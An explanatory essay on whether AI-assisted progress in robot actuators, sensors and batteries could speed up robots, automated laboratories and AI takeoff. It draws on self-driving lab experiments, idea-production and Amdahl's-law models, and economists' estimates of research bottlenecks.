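# Sensors, actuators, batteries and takeoff speed: whether AI-driven hardware progress would speed up robots and automated laboratories

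## The question and the background it needs

Robots and automated laboratories need motors to move things, sensors to measure them and, if the machine has to travel, a battery. AI systems have begun to take part in research on these parts, which raises the possibility of a feedback loop in which AI helps improve the parts, better parts make better robots and laboratories, and those machines run the experiments and build the equipment needed for further progress. The speed of this loop could affect the speed of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years, and slow if it takes decades.

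### One battery material

In November 2025 a group at Berkeley began searching for a better solid electrolyte for batteries and left most of the choices to a language model (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*). An electrolyte is the material that charged atoms travel through from one electrode of a battery to the other. In most batteries it is a liquid that can catch fire, and a solid one could be safer and allow the battery to store more energy. The candidates were lithium chlorides mixed with other metals, many of which spoil at a trace of moisture, so the whole laboratory was inside a sealed box full of nitrogen.

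OpenAI's GPT-5 read the results so far and proposed the next composition. Two robot arms worked with automatic equipment to weigh the powders, mix them, heat them in a furnace and grind the product. A person then sealed each sample under plastic film so that an X-ray instrument outside the box could identify what had formed. A press and a pair of electrodes measured the conductivity. The results went back to GPT-5 and the cycle began again.

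The group made and measured 352 samples in 53 days. People designed 89 of them, and the AI agents proposed the other 263. A sample counted as a success if it conducted well enough, the intended crystal made up more than 80% of its weight, and no strong X-ray signal was left unexplained. Such a sample is a promising powder, still a long way from a battery. None of the 77 samples in the opening, human-designed batch succeeded. One of the first 75 samples the agents proposed did, as did four of the last 75. The counts are so small that luck could explain part of this improvement.

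Dispensing, mixing and grinding took about 76 minutes per sample, while heating took 21 hours. This made the furnace a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that limits the output of a whole process however much the other inputs improve. A more capable model could not have shortened the heating unless it had found a recipe that needed less, but it could have chosen better samples and so reached a good one in fewer runs. To ease the bottleneck, the group ran two furnaces side by side, each with room for six samples. Running without a pause, these could have heated about fourteen samples a day. The campaign averaged fewer than seven, presumably because samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme, and because people still did some of the handling.

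Even before GPT-5, proposing a material was easier than making it. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Murugesan and Troyer, 2024) describes how about a thousand cloud machines narrowed 32.6 million candidate materials to 23 in less than 80 hours. The team then tried to make four candidates in the laboratory. Attempts to make three of them all produced the same well-known compound, and only the fourth had the predicted structure. Stanford University's *Battery material predicted by AI shows promise in the lab* reports that another electrolyte did well in tests at the end of a research effort that had begun seven years earlier. Yi Cui, the senior author of that work, said that making one new material and verifying its conductivity takes years.

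After that, somebody must still turn the powder into a working cell, check that the cell survives repeated charging, manufacture it in quantity and fit it into a robot. If the robot then works in a battery laboratory, that closes the loop. Some battery laboratories do use robots. In November 2026 AIST, a Japanese national research institute, announced one that handles up to ten samples of solid-state battery material on a single command, from weighing the powder to storing the product (AIST's *全固体電池材料の探索を支えるロボット実験システムを開発*). Better batteries wouldn't help a robot arm that stays at a bench, because it can run on mains power, but they would help robots that move between benches or work outside the laboratory.

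People often conflate two claims. The first is that AI-driven progress in components would speed up robotics and automated laboratories. Qichao Hu, the head of the battery company SES AI, makes a version of this claim in *SES AI eyes robotics boom with 'vibe research' tool for battery materials* (Nam, 2026). Hu, whose company sells a tool for discovering battery materials with AI, says such discovery will be key to higher-capacity cells for robots. The second claim is that physical bottlenecks determine whether a fast takeoff occurs. Either could be true without the other. Components might improve quickly and speed up every laboratory, while AI advanced rapidly through better software that didn't depend on them. Or components might already be good enough that improving them would speed up very little, and building factories would be the bottleneck.

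### Takeoff and the two explosions

Whether hardware such as a furnace can delay a takeoff depends on the kind of takeoff. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two kinds in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Capability takeoff concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Davidson measures it mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Impact takeoff concerns how long it takes to go from AI that has a significant effect on the world to AI that has a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson defines "significant" as adding roughly $5 trillion a year to world output, and "transformative" as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example a tenfold rise in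 the growth rate.

A cognitive task here is anything that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. Part of a plumber's job therefore counts, such as looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next, but turning the wrench does not. By this measure, capability takeoff could finish in a world without any useful robots.

The two takeoffs can therefore happen at different speeds. A fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff if regulation or scarce equipment kept capable AI out of the economy and those obstacles eased only over decades. The reverse could happen if businesses adopt more advanced systems with less delay than they adopted earlier ones. In Davidson's growth model, adding an unlimited amount of AI thinking while the world's machines, buildings and technology stay fixed raises output only about fourfold. Further growth requires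 more equipment or better technology.

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid AI progress that follows once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes versions of it by how much of the chip industry has to be involved. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses its title term to mean accelerating growth of physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves.

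The speed of technological progress in general falls somewhere between the speeds of AI's own improvement and physical production, so there are three speeds to keep track of. Research on batteries or motors is partly thinking, which an intelligence explosion would make abundant, and partly experiment, which needs equipment. Davidson and Hadshar allow that some kinds of technological progress might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because of a lack of places to run the experiments.

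### What the parts do

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on them. Suppose a robot has to pick up a glass vial. A camera locates the vial, and motors at the shoulder, elbow and wrist move the hand to it. Other sensors measure the angle of each joint so that the control software can calculate where the hand is. As the fingers close, the robot needs to measure how hard it is pressing, because too little force drops the vial and too much breaks it.

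An actuator is a device that turns energy into motion or force. In a robot it is usually an electric motor with a gearbox, because a motor spins fast with little force and the joint needs slower, stronger movement. A sensor turns something physical, such as light, position or pressure, into a signal that software can use. The robot also has to carry the battery that powers these parts. A bigger battery holds more energy but weighs more, so the motors spend part of the extra energy moving it. Engineers therefore care about energy density, the energy a battery stores per unit of mass or volume.

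In an automated laboratory, machines carry out the experiments. Researchers call the laboratory self-driving when software also chooses the next experiment. Like a robot, an automated laboratory has actuators and sensors. The actuators are robot arms, powder dispensers, mixers and presses. The sensors include the instruments that measure the result, and the quality of these instruments determines how much anyone can learn from an experiment.

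A recent experiment in Tokyo illustrates the point about sensors. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 run an automated laboratory that grows thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common material for a battery's positive electrode. The model chose the temperature for each film and predicted the outcome before the machines made it. Its first guess, 600 °C, failed. After 18 experiments it had found that good films form only at about 650 °C and above, and that 670 °C gives the best. The films were scored using X-rays, and all those grown below 650 °C scored equally badly. An electron microscope showed that the coolest of these were almost featureless, while those grown from 400 to 630 °C had bright particles scattered over the surface. With X-rays alone, the model could not have told them apart. In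 the Berkeley group's laboratory, by contrast, the agents often explained a result by how the metal atoms were arranged in the crystal, but no instrument there could check this.

Batteries matter less to the running of such a place. They are more often what it studies.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By then, AI was very good at work that needs no body. In August, Binder (2026) wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. In the laboratory, as in Tokyo, models could plan a series of experiments and interpret the results, though people had chosen the problem and built the equipment. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, still thought current systems were far from artificial general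 intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He had tried to hand over his own job to AI without success.

Robots were further behind. About five million worked in factories (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026), but the typical industrial arm repeats programmed motions. Companies promote humanoids, which have arms and a roughly human build, for general manual work, but there were still few of them. Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 range from 22,000 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026) to 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Even the higher figure is under 1% of the number of robots in factories. The Chinese industry report that supplied it describes humanoids moving into routine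 use at scale, but industry data cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) show most of them still in laboratories and showrooms, even after shipments rose fourfold in a year.

### The main positions

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, though they think physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill say in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. Binder thinks that robot hardware is not the bottleneck and that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

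In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about what robots lack. Cotra leans towards better brains, while Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, making the most of today's hardware would let robots do some useful work but nothing like the full range of human tasks. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan believes that the outside world limits the speed of AI development itself, because systems have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from those failures.

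## How better components could feed back into research

The feedback loop has four links: research on a component, its use in robots or instruments, the work these machines do, and the effect of the results on the next round of research. Every link also needs inputs from outside the loop, so a gain at the start can shrink or disappear before it reaches the next round.

### The loop, link by link

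An AI system could propose a new tooth shape for a reducer, the precision gearbox at a robot's joint, and simulate how the teeth would carry the load. Engineers would still have to cut the gears and run them until they wear to find out whether the design works, which takes machine tools, test rigs and time. This link produces a tested design. The link breaks if AI produces proposals faster than anyone can test them, or if the best design needs a precision that no factory can achieve at a reasonable price.

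A robot maker then has to put the reducer into a robot, which takes factory capacity and often a redesign of the arm around the new part. The resulting robot should be cheaper, faster, more precise or able to work longer between repairs. But if the reducer accounts for little of the robot's cost, even a much cheaper one makes the robot only slightly cheaper. A reducer that can withstand more force also doesn't improve an arm whose motor can't supply that force.

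Robots in a laboratory need samples, chemicals and measuring instruments to produce data, and robots in a factory need materials and power to produce goods. Most of these robots will do work unrelated to reducers. A robot that stacks boxes in a warehouse helps gear research only through the money it earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both a technological route back to research, in which progress in one field helps research in others, and an economic route, in which higher output pays for more research.

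Finally, the results have to change what researchers try next. Measurements of battery powders don't show how gears wear, and repeating nearly identical measurements teaches researchers little. Some knowledge may also come only from making and using things on a large scale. In that case, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out, even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate the information they need.

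Each cycle of the loop also takes time. If developing a part, putting it into production and installing the new robots took five years, the loop could contribute almost nothing to a takeoff that lasted one year, however large the gain per cycle. The delay matters less over decades. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added investment delays of a few years to a model of a growing AI workforce, and the predicted growth rate fell only slightly.

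### Cheaper, faster or newly possible

A better component can make a task cheaper, faster or more reliable, or make possible a task that no machine could do before. These gains differ in whether a laboratory could have achieved the same thing with more of the old machines. If the price of a robot arm halves, a laboratory can buy two for the price of one, but a bigger budget would also have let it buy two. Two slow arms can handle as many vials an hour as one arm that is twice as fast, provided there is room for both. Extra machines can also make up for poor reliability, although a spare is a poor substitute for a reliable machine when a fault during the night ruins a batch.

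In the Tokyo thin-film experiment, by contrast, no number of extra X-ray scans would have distinguished the failed films from one another, but an electron microscope did. Only an improvement that makes a new task possible removes a barrier outright, while lower cost and higher speed let a laboratory do more of what it could already do.

Removing one barrier may leave another in place. A robot hand that could seal powder samples under plastic film would have spared the Berkeley group a manual step, but the furnace would still have been the bottleneck.

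### When progress accelerates

To work out whether such a loop speeds up or fades, economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. According to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, others have since applied it to particular technologies, such as computer hardware and crops. It reads:

dA/dt ÷ A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

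- A is the level of the technology, for example the force an actuator produces per kilogram.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate.
- R is research input, which includes people, AI systems and experiments.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up progress. At 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
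- β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. At 2, once the technology is twice as good, the same research yields a quarter of the growth rate.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts research into a rate of progress.

Suppose that research input, R, rises with technology as A^η, where η (eta) measures the strength of the feedback. When η is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles research input. Substituting A^η for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λη − β), so progress accelerates only when λη exceeds β. If λη is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the feedback can add research, and progress slows.

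With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, η must exceed 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.7, which means that doubling the technology has to bring more than six times as much research. The table shows what happens at different values of η if the first doubling of the technology takes ten years and research grows only through the loop.

| η | Research input after technology doubles | Time for the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
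| 0 | unchanged | 40 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 24 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 14 years |
| 2.67 | 6.3 times | 10 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 8.4 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 5 years |

An accelerating loop can still be slow. At an η of 3, the fifth doubling takes five years, half as long as the first, but it begins only after 31 years. At an η of 4, an infinite number of doublings would take 20 years in total, so the equation predicts infinite technology at that point. Some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then.

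A loop that fails the condition may still be useful. Suppose a one-time improvement, such as a new robot hand, doubles the number of experiments, with no further feedback. With the same β and λ, progress is 68% faster at first, but the speedup fades because researchers reach the harder problems sooner. In the long run, the technology is about 30% ahead of where it would have been, but it grows no faster. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a large enough level effect, packed into a short period, would look like explosive growth while it lasted.

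A constant speed-up requires research input to keep growing. Suppose bigger budgets increase research input by 4% a year, regardless of feedback. Without feedback, technology eventually grows at λ/β times 4%, or 1.5% a year. With feedback, the steady growth rate is λn ÷ (β − λη), where n is the 4% growth from budgets. That gives 2.4% a year at an η of 1 and 6% at an η of 2. Neither loop accelerates indefinitely, but the stronger one makes progress four times as fast as it would be without feedback, for as long as budgets keep growing.

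### Why a growing stock of robots relaxes the condition

For a single component, η is probably small. Suppose actuators make up half the cost of a robot, and robots make up half the cost of an experiment. Halving the price of actuators then cuts the cost of an experiment by an eighth, so a fixed budget buys 14% more experiments. η is then about 0.2, far below 2.7.

This calculation doesn't account for robots accumulating. A robot bought this year still works next year, and if it produces goods, its owner can spend part of the proceeds on another one. Trammell and Korinek work out the effect for an economy in which machines can also do the research. Let α (alpha) be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. If investors always put the same share of output into machines, the stock of machines eventually rises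 by 1% too. That raises output by another α%, which pays for still more machines. The total percentage rise in output, 1 + α + α² and so on, is 1 ÷ (1 − α), which replaces η.

At present α is about a third, so η would be 1.5. That isn't enough in the worked example, where α would have to exceed 0.625. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a similar threshold of 0.68 from estimates for the American economy. Automation could raise α well above that, because machines would do work that now requires people. If production no longer needed people and only land and other natural resources remained scarce, with a 5% share of the economy, α would be 0.95 and η would be 20.

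In the extreme case, α is 1 and machines can make more machines without running short of anything else. The stock of robots then grows even if technology doesn't improve. If the stock doubled every year and research input doubled with it, technology would improve by about 30% a year in the worked example. If better technology also let the robots multiply faster, progress would accelerate whatever the value of β.

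This condition is much easier to meet, but it applies to a different loop. A now stands for the technology of the whole economy, and α approaches 1 only when machines can do nearly everything from mining to final assembly. A better reducer on its own changes A very little. It might contribute more by letting machines do a job that still needs human hands, which would raise α.

### What researchers have measured

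*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known estimates of β. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and generally estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, the number of researchers in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in productivity has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years.

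Research productivity fell even faster for computer chips, by about 7% a year. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Yet β is lower for chips than for almost anything else in the study, because density grew by 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, where productivity rose by only about 1.5% a year, β is 3.4. The group also studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, where seven of eight estimates lie between 2.5 and 7.2. The eighth, for cotton, is negative, meaning that research became more productive.

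These figures assume that λ is 1, so η has to exceed β. Changing this assumption has little effect on the threshold. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75, research productivity in the whole economy fell by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%. That lowers β to about 2.6, but dividing by 0.75 brings the threshold for η back to about 3.5. A technology that behaved like chips would need hardly any feedback to accelerate, while one that behaved like corn would need a great deal. The worked example, with a threshold of 2.7, is near the bottom of the range for crops.

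The estimate for chips is too low if the industry benefited from research done elsewhere, because the count of researchers excludes the people who did that work. The economy-wide estimate may be too high for research done by AI. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew. Correcting for this lowers the threshold for η to about 1.7, and adding copies of the best AI model would not lower average ability in this way.

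Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute this interpretation. They find that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose across all American firms between 1977 and 2017, and conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas has held back growth. This weakens the case for reading the economy-wide figure as a measure of how hard research has become. It has less force against the figures for chips and crops, which are based on product performance, because a patent benefits a robot arm only if the part gets better.

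Researchers know less about λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects earlier estimates of the response of new ideas to research effort, which range from 0.10 to 0.85. Researchers can infer the ratio of λ to β from historical growth rates, but not the size of either. For a given η, the ratio determines whether the loop accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β.

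A fixed λ also implies that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and uses a robot factory as an example. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work usefully at once. How quickly such tools improve is therefore another unknown in the equation, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied it.

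Nobody has measured β, λ or η for robot actuators, reducers, tactile sensors or batteries. Half of the necessary data exists in rough form. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated from patterns of patent citations that 1,757 technologies improve at rates from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and they know of no trustworthy data on how its cost falls with production.

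The answer also depends heavily on how fast research input grows. When both rates are steady, the threshold for η equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of the technology. If a reducer improves by 10% a year, for example, η has to exceed 0.5 when research on it grows by 5% a year, and 3 when research grows by 30%.

That research is hard to count because a reducer also benefits from work on steel, bearings, lubricants and machine tools. Bloom and colleagues had to leave out several technologies for this reason. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but didn't know how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues report that even where data exist, often no measure of research input explains the pace of progress better than assuming that research has no effect.

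Components might improve quickly even if their own feedback loop is weak, because AI researchers could come from outside that loop. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors is enough to make growth explosive within six years. In reducer design, this would mean a huge rise in n, the growth of research from outside the loop. Progress would then be fast even if η were zero, provided that extra thinking counts as extra research without more test rigs.

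## How one slow step limits a faster process

How much extra thinking speeds up research depends on what share of the work is thinking and how easily thinking can replace experiments.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose it takes two years to develop a new reducer. Engineers spend half of that time thinking (reading, designing and interpreting results) and the other half cutting gears and running them on a test rig. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, that year shrinks to less than four days. Cutting and testing the gears still takes a year, so the project becomes only about twice as fast.

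This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does little for a program if much of it has to run one step at a time. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If thinking takes half of a project's time (p = 0.5) and becomes a hundred times faster (s = 100), the whole project becomes 1.98 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only make it twice as fast. If thinking took 90% of the time, the same hundredfold improvement would make the project about nine times as fast. In the Berkeley group's battery laboratory, where the furnace took most of the time, robots that worked instantly would have finished each sample only about 6% sooner.

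Faster AI makes better laboratory hardware more valuable. Before AI, halving the testing time would have made the reducer project a third faster. Once AI cuts the thinking to four days, halving the testing time makes the project almost twice as fast.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, though. A team with far more thinking available might run fewer or different tests, so the gain could be more than twofold.

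### Parallel and serial experiments

A laboratory can speed up some physical work by buying more equipment. Screening 1,000 powders at one a day takes nearly three years, but with 1,000 test stations it takes a day. More stations would not shorten a test that requires ageing a sample for a year.

Experiments also have to run in sequence when each one depends on the result of the last. In the Tokyo thin-film experiment, GPT-5.5 chose the temperature for each film after seeing how the earlier ones had turned out. A laboratory with 18 growth chambers could have tried 18 temperatures at once and seen roughly where good films begin, but it would have wasted more films. Running experiments in parallel works when researchers know in advance what range to cover. If the first round reveals an unexpected problem, such as a lubricant that degrades a seal, the remedy has to be tested in another round.

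The minimum time for a project is the number of rounds that must follow one another multiplied by the length of each round. Five rounds of one-year tests take at least five years. Cheaper robots allow more samples in each round, and faster robots shorten a round if the robots' speed was the limit, but neither reduces the time a gear takes to wear out.

### How easily thinking replaces experiments

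Economists have a formula for cases in which one input can partly replace another. For research that uses cognitive work and physical work, it reads:

Y = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- Y is research output.
- C is the amount of cognitive work, and P the amount of physical work, such as experiments.
- a is the weight on cognitive work, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

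With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P). When C and P are both 1, Y is also 1. If C alone then increases, 0.5/C shrinks towards zero and Y rises towards 2 but never reaches it. At C = 100, Y is about 1.98, the same factor that a hundredfold increase in thinking gave in the reducer project.

When the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive, so the term containing C grows without limit as C does, and output has no ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of C and P, which also has no ceiling. The table shows how much the elasticity matters when the weights are equal and physical work stays fixed.

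| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | no ceiling |

The ceiling depends on the amount of physical work, P, so doubling P doubles the ceiling. If thinking became almost unlimited and the elasticity was below 1, research output would grow about as fast as laboratories could add experiments.

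The elasticity is probably higher over ten years than over one month. Within a month, a laboratory's furnaces and the way it uses them are fixed, so extra thinking can do little except plan the next batch better. Over several years, the same team could write a simulator, build different equipment or choose products that are easier to test. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the whole economy, where machines and workers replace each other more easily once firms have had time to hand new tasks to machines.

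There is also an opposite effect. The first extra thinking can go into easy savings, such as cancelling badly designed tests, but a thousandfold increase in thinking would use these up. A formula with a single constant elasticity leaves out both effects.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the economy as a fixed list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in their model is 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. The tasks that improve slowest, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, therefore hold back total output.

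To find out how quickly machines had taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how many were automated in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined the counts with official productivity statistics and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

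One study finds that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would soon have achieved little, because the tasks still done by people would have limited total output. If that pattern also holds for robots, an actuator that makes an arm faster at a job it already does is worth less than a hand that lets the arm take over a new job.

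These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If tasks moved to machines only half as quickly as ChatGPT estimated, the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The evidence for a low elasticity is stronger. Computer chips hold tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing easily replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between machines and workers. None of these figures measures the elasticity between thinking and experiments in a laboratory, which could be quite different.

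Small changes in the elasticity have large effects on output. Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of the economy, and nothing else changed. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. At 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti used in January 2026, it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. Davidson's growth model has a ceiling of about fourfold, which is higher than any of these.

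In the projections, automation continues and feeds back into research. The results have changed between versions, so the table compares the January draft by Jones and Tonetti, the 29 March draft that the historical findings above come from, and the results that Jones (2026) presented in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* on 1 May. Each figure compares projected output per person with what it would be if growth stayed at its present rate.

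| Version | 2040, past pattern continues | 2060, past pattern continues | 2040, all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% higher | 19% higher | not included |
| March draft | 3% higher | 13% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| May slides | 4% higher | 15% higher | 3.2 times as high |

The 4% that *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes comes from the January draft, which carried a warning that its numbers were likely to change. The slow scenario has changed more than the table shows. Growth explodes if Jones and Tonetti's measure of the strength of the feedback is above 1. That measure fell from 1.40 in the January draft to 0.95 in the March draft, so growth in this scenario now settles at 19% a year in the very long run instead of rising without limit.

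The scenarios differ much more than the drafts do. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth in the March draft approaches 10% a year in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The small gains in the first two columns therefore depend on AI automating work at about the pace of earlier machines, as well as on weak links. They also depend on people getting only 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a number Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

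A post on the blog Bayesian Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects to the assumed pace. Its author expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, but a shortage of energy or test equipment could still hold back everything else, and the elasticity would determine by how much. The post is right, though, that the weak links in this model are jobs that people still do, so most of the delay would disappear if robots learned those jobs within a few years.

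The model could also be too optimistic about a fast scenario. It assumes that research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so a richer economy automatically gets more research done. It leaves out experiments that take a year regardless of the budget.

In a 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth (about ten times as fast as today's). They thought most of the objections, which included production bottlenecks, were unlikely to be decisive. However, they named physical bottlenecks in production among the main questions that remained open, and advised against high confidence in either direction. They were considering AI that can replace human labour broadly, so their question was whether physical bottlenecks would limit growth once the human ones were mostly gone.

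### What scientists report

There are signs that AI has already shifted the bottleneck in science towards experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. More of them reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than a shrinking one, and Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, puts the share with a growing backlog at nearly half. Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, conclude that bottlenecks are moving to physical experiments and the checking of results.

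This kind of survey is good evidence of what scientists notice in their own work, but it can't show how much faster they make discoveries or whether AI caused the change in the backlog. The hours saved are also the scientists' own estimates.

A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, either. AI makes it easy to produce hypotheses, including ones that nobody would have bothered to write down before. A laboratory that tests the best ten of 1,000 ideas has a much longer backlog than one that tests ten out of 20, but it may well discover more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that experiments remain slow and expensive, and that scientists are unlikely to test an AI's hypothesis without good reason to expect a result. To measure the slowdown directly, researchers would have to follow laboratories over time and count their successful results with and without AI.

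Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with this pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about research. In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that is a forecast.

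Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks least suited to AI, which included most physical work. The summary also reports an economic model in which current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by 15 or 16. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, a sixteenfold limit would mean that physical steps take about 6% of the time in these fields. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Research on gears and batteries involves long tests, so it probably resembles chemistry more than statistics.

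### A part that must last ten years

People who doubt that a slow step will hold back research usually say that researchers can choose better experiments, use simulation, put more money into whatever is scarce, or redesign the whole process. These approaches are all hard to apply to a gear reducer that has to last ten years in a robot joint that moves for eight hours a day. The most direct test is to run the reducer on that schedule for ten years, and if the gears fail in the ninth year, the next design needs another ten-year test.

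AI could choose the designs better. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that across science, even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare the results so far with many hypotheses and plan a more informative experiment. Some biomedical researchers already work in a similar way. Google's Co-Scientist has AI agents debate and rank hypotheses, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how experts then choose which ones get laboratory time. If a team would otherwise have needed three rounds of testing to find a good reducer, finding one in the first round would save 20 years, but that round would still take ten.

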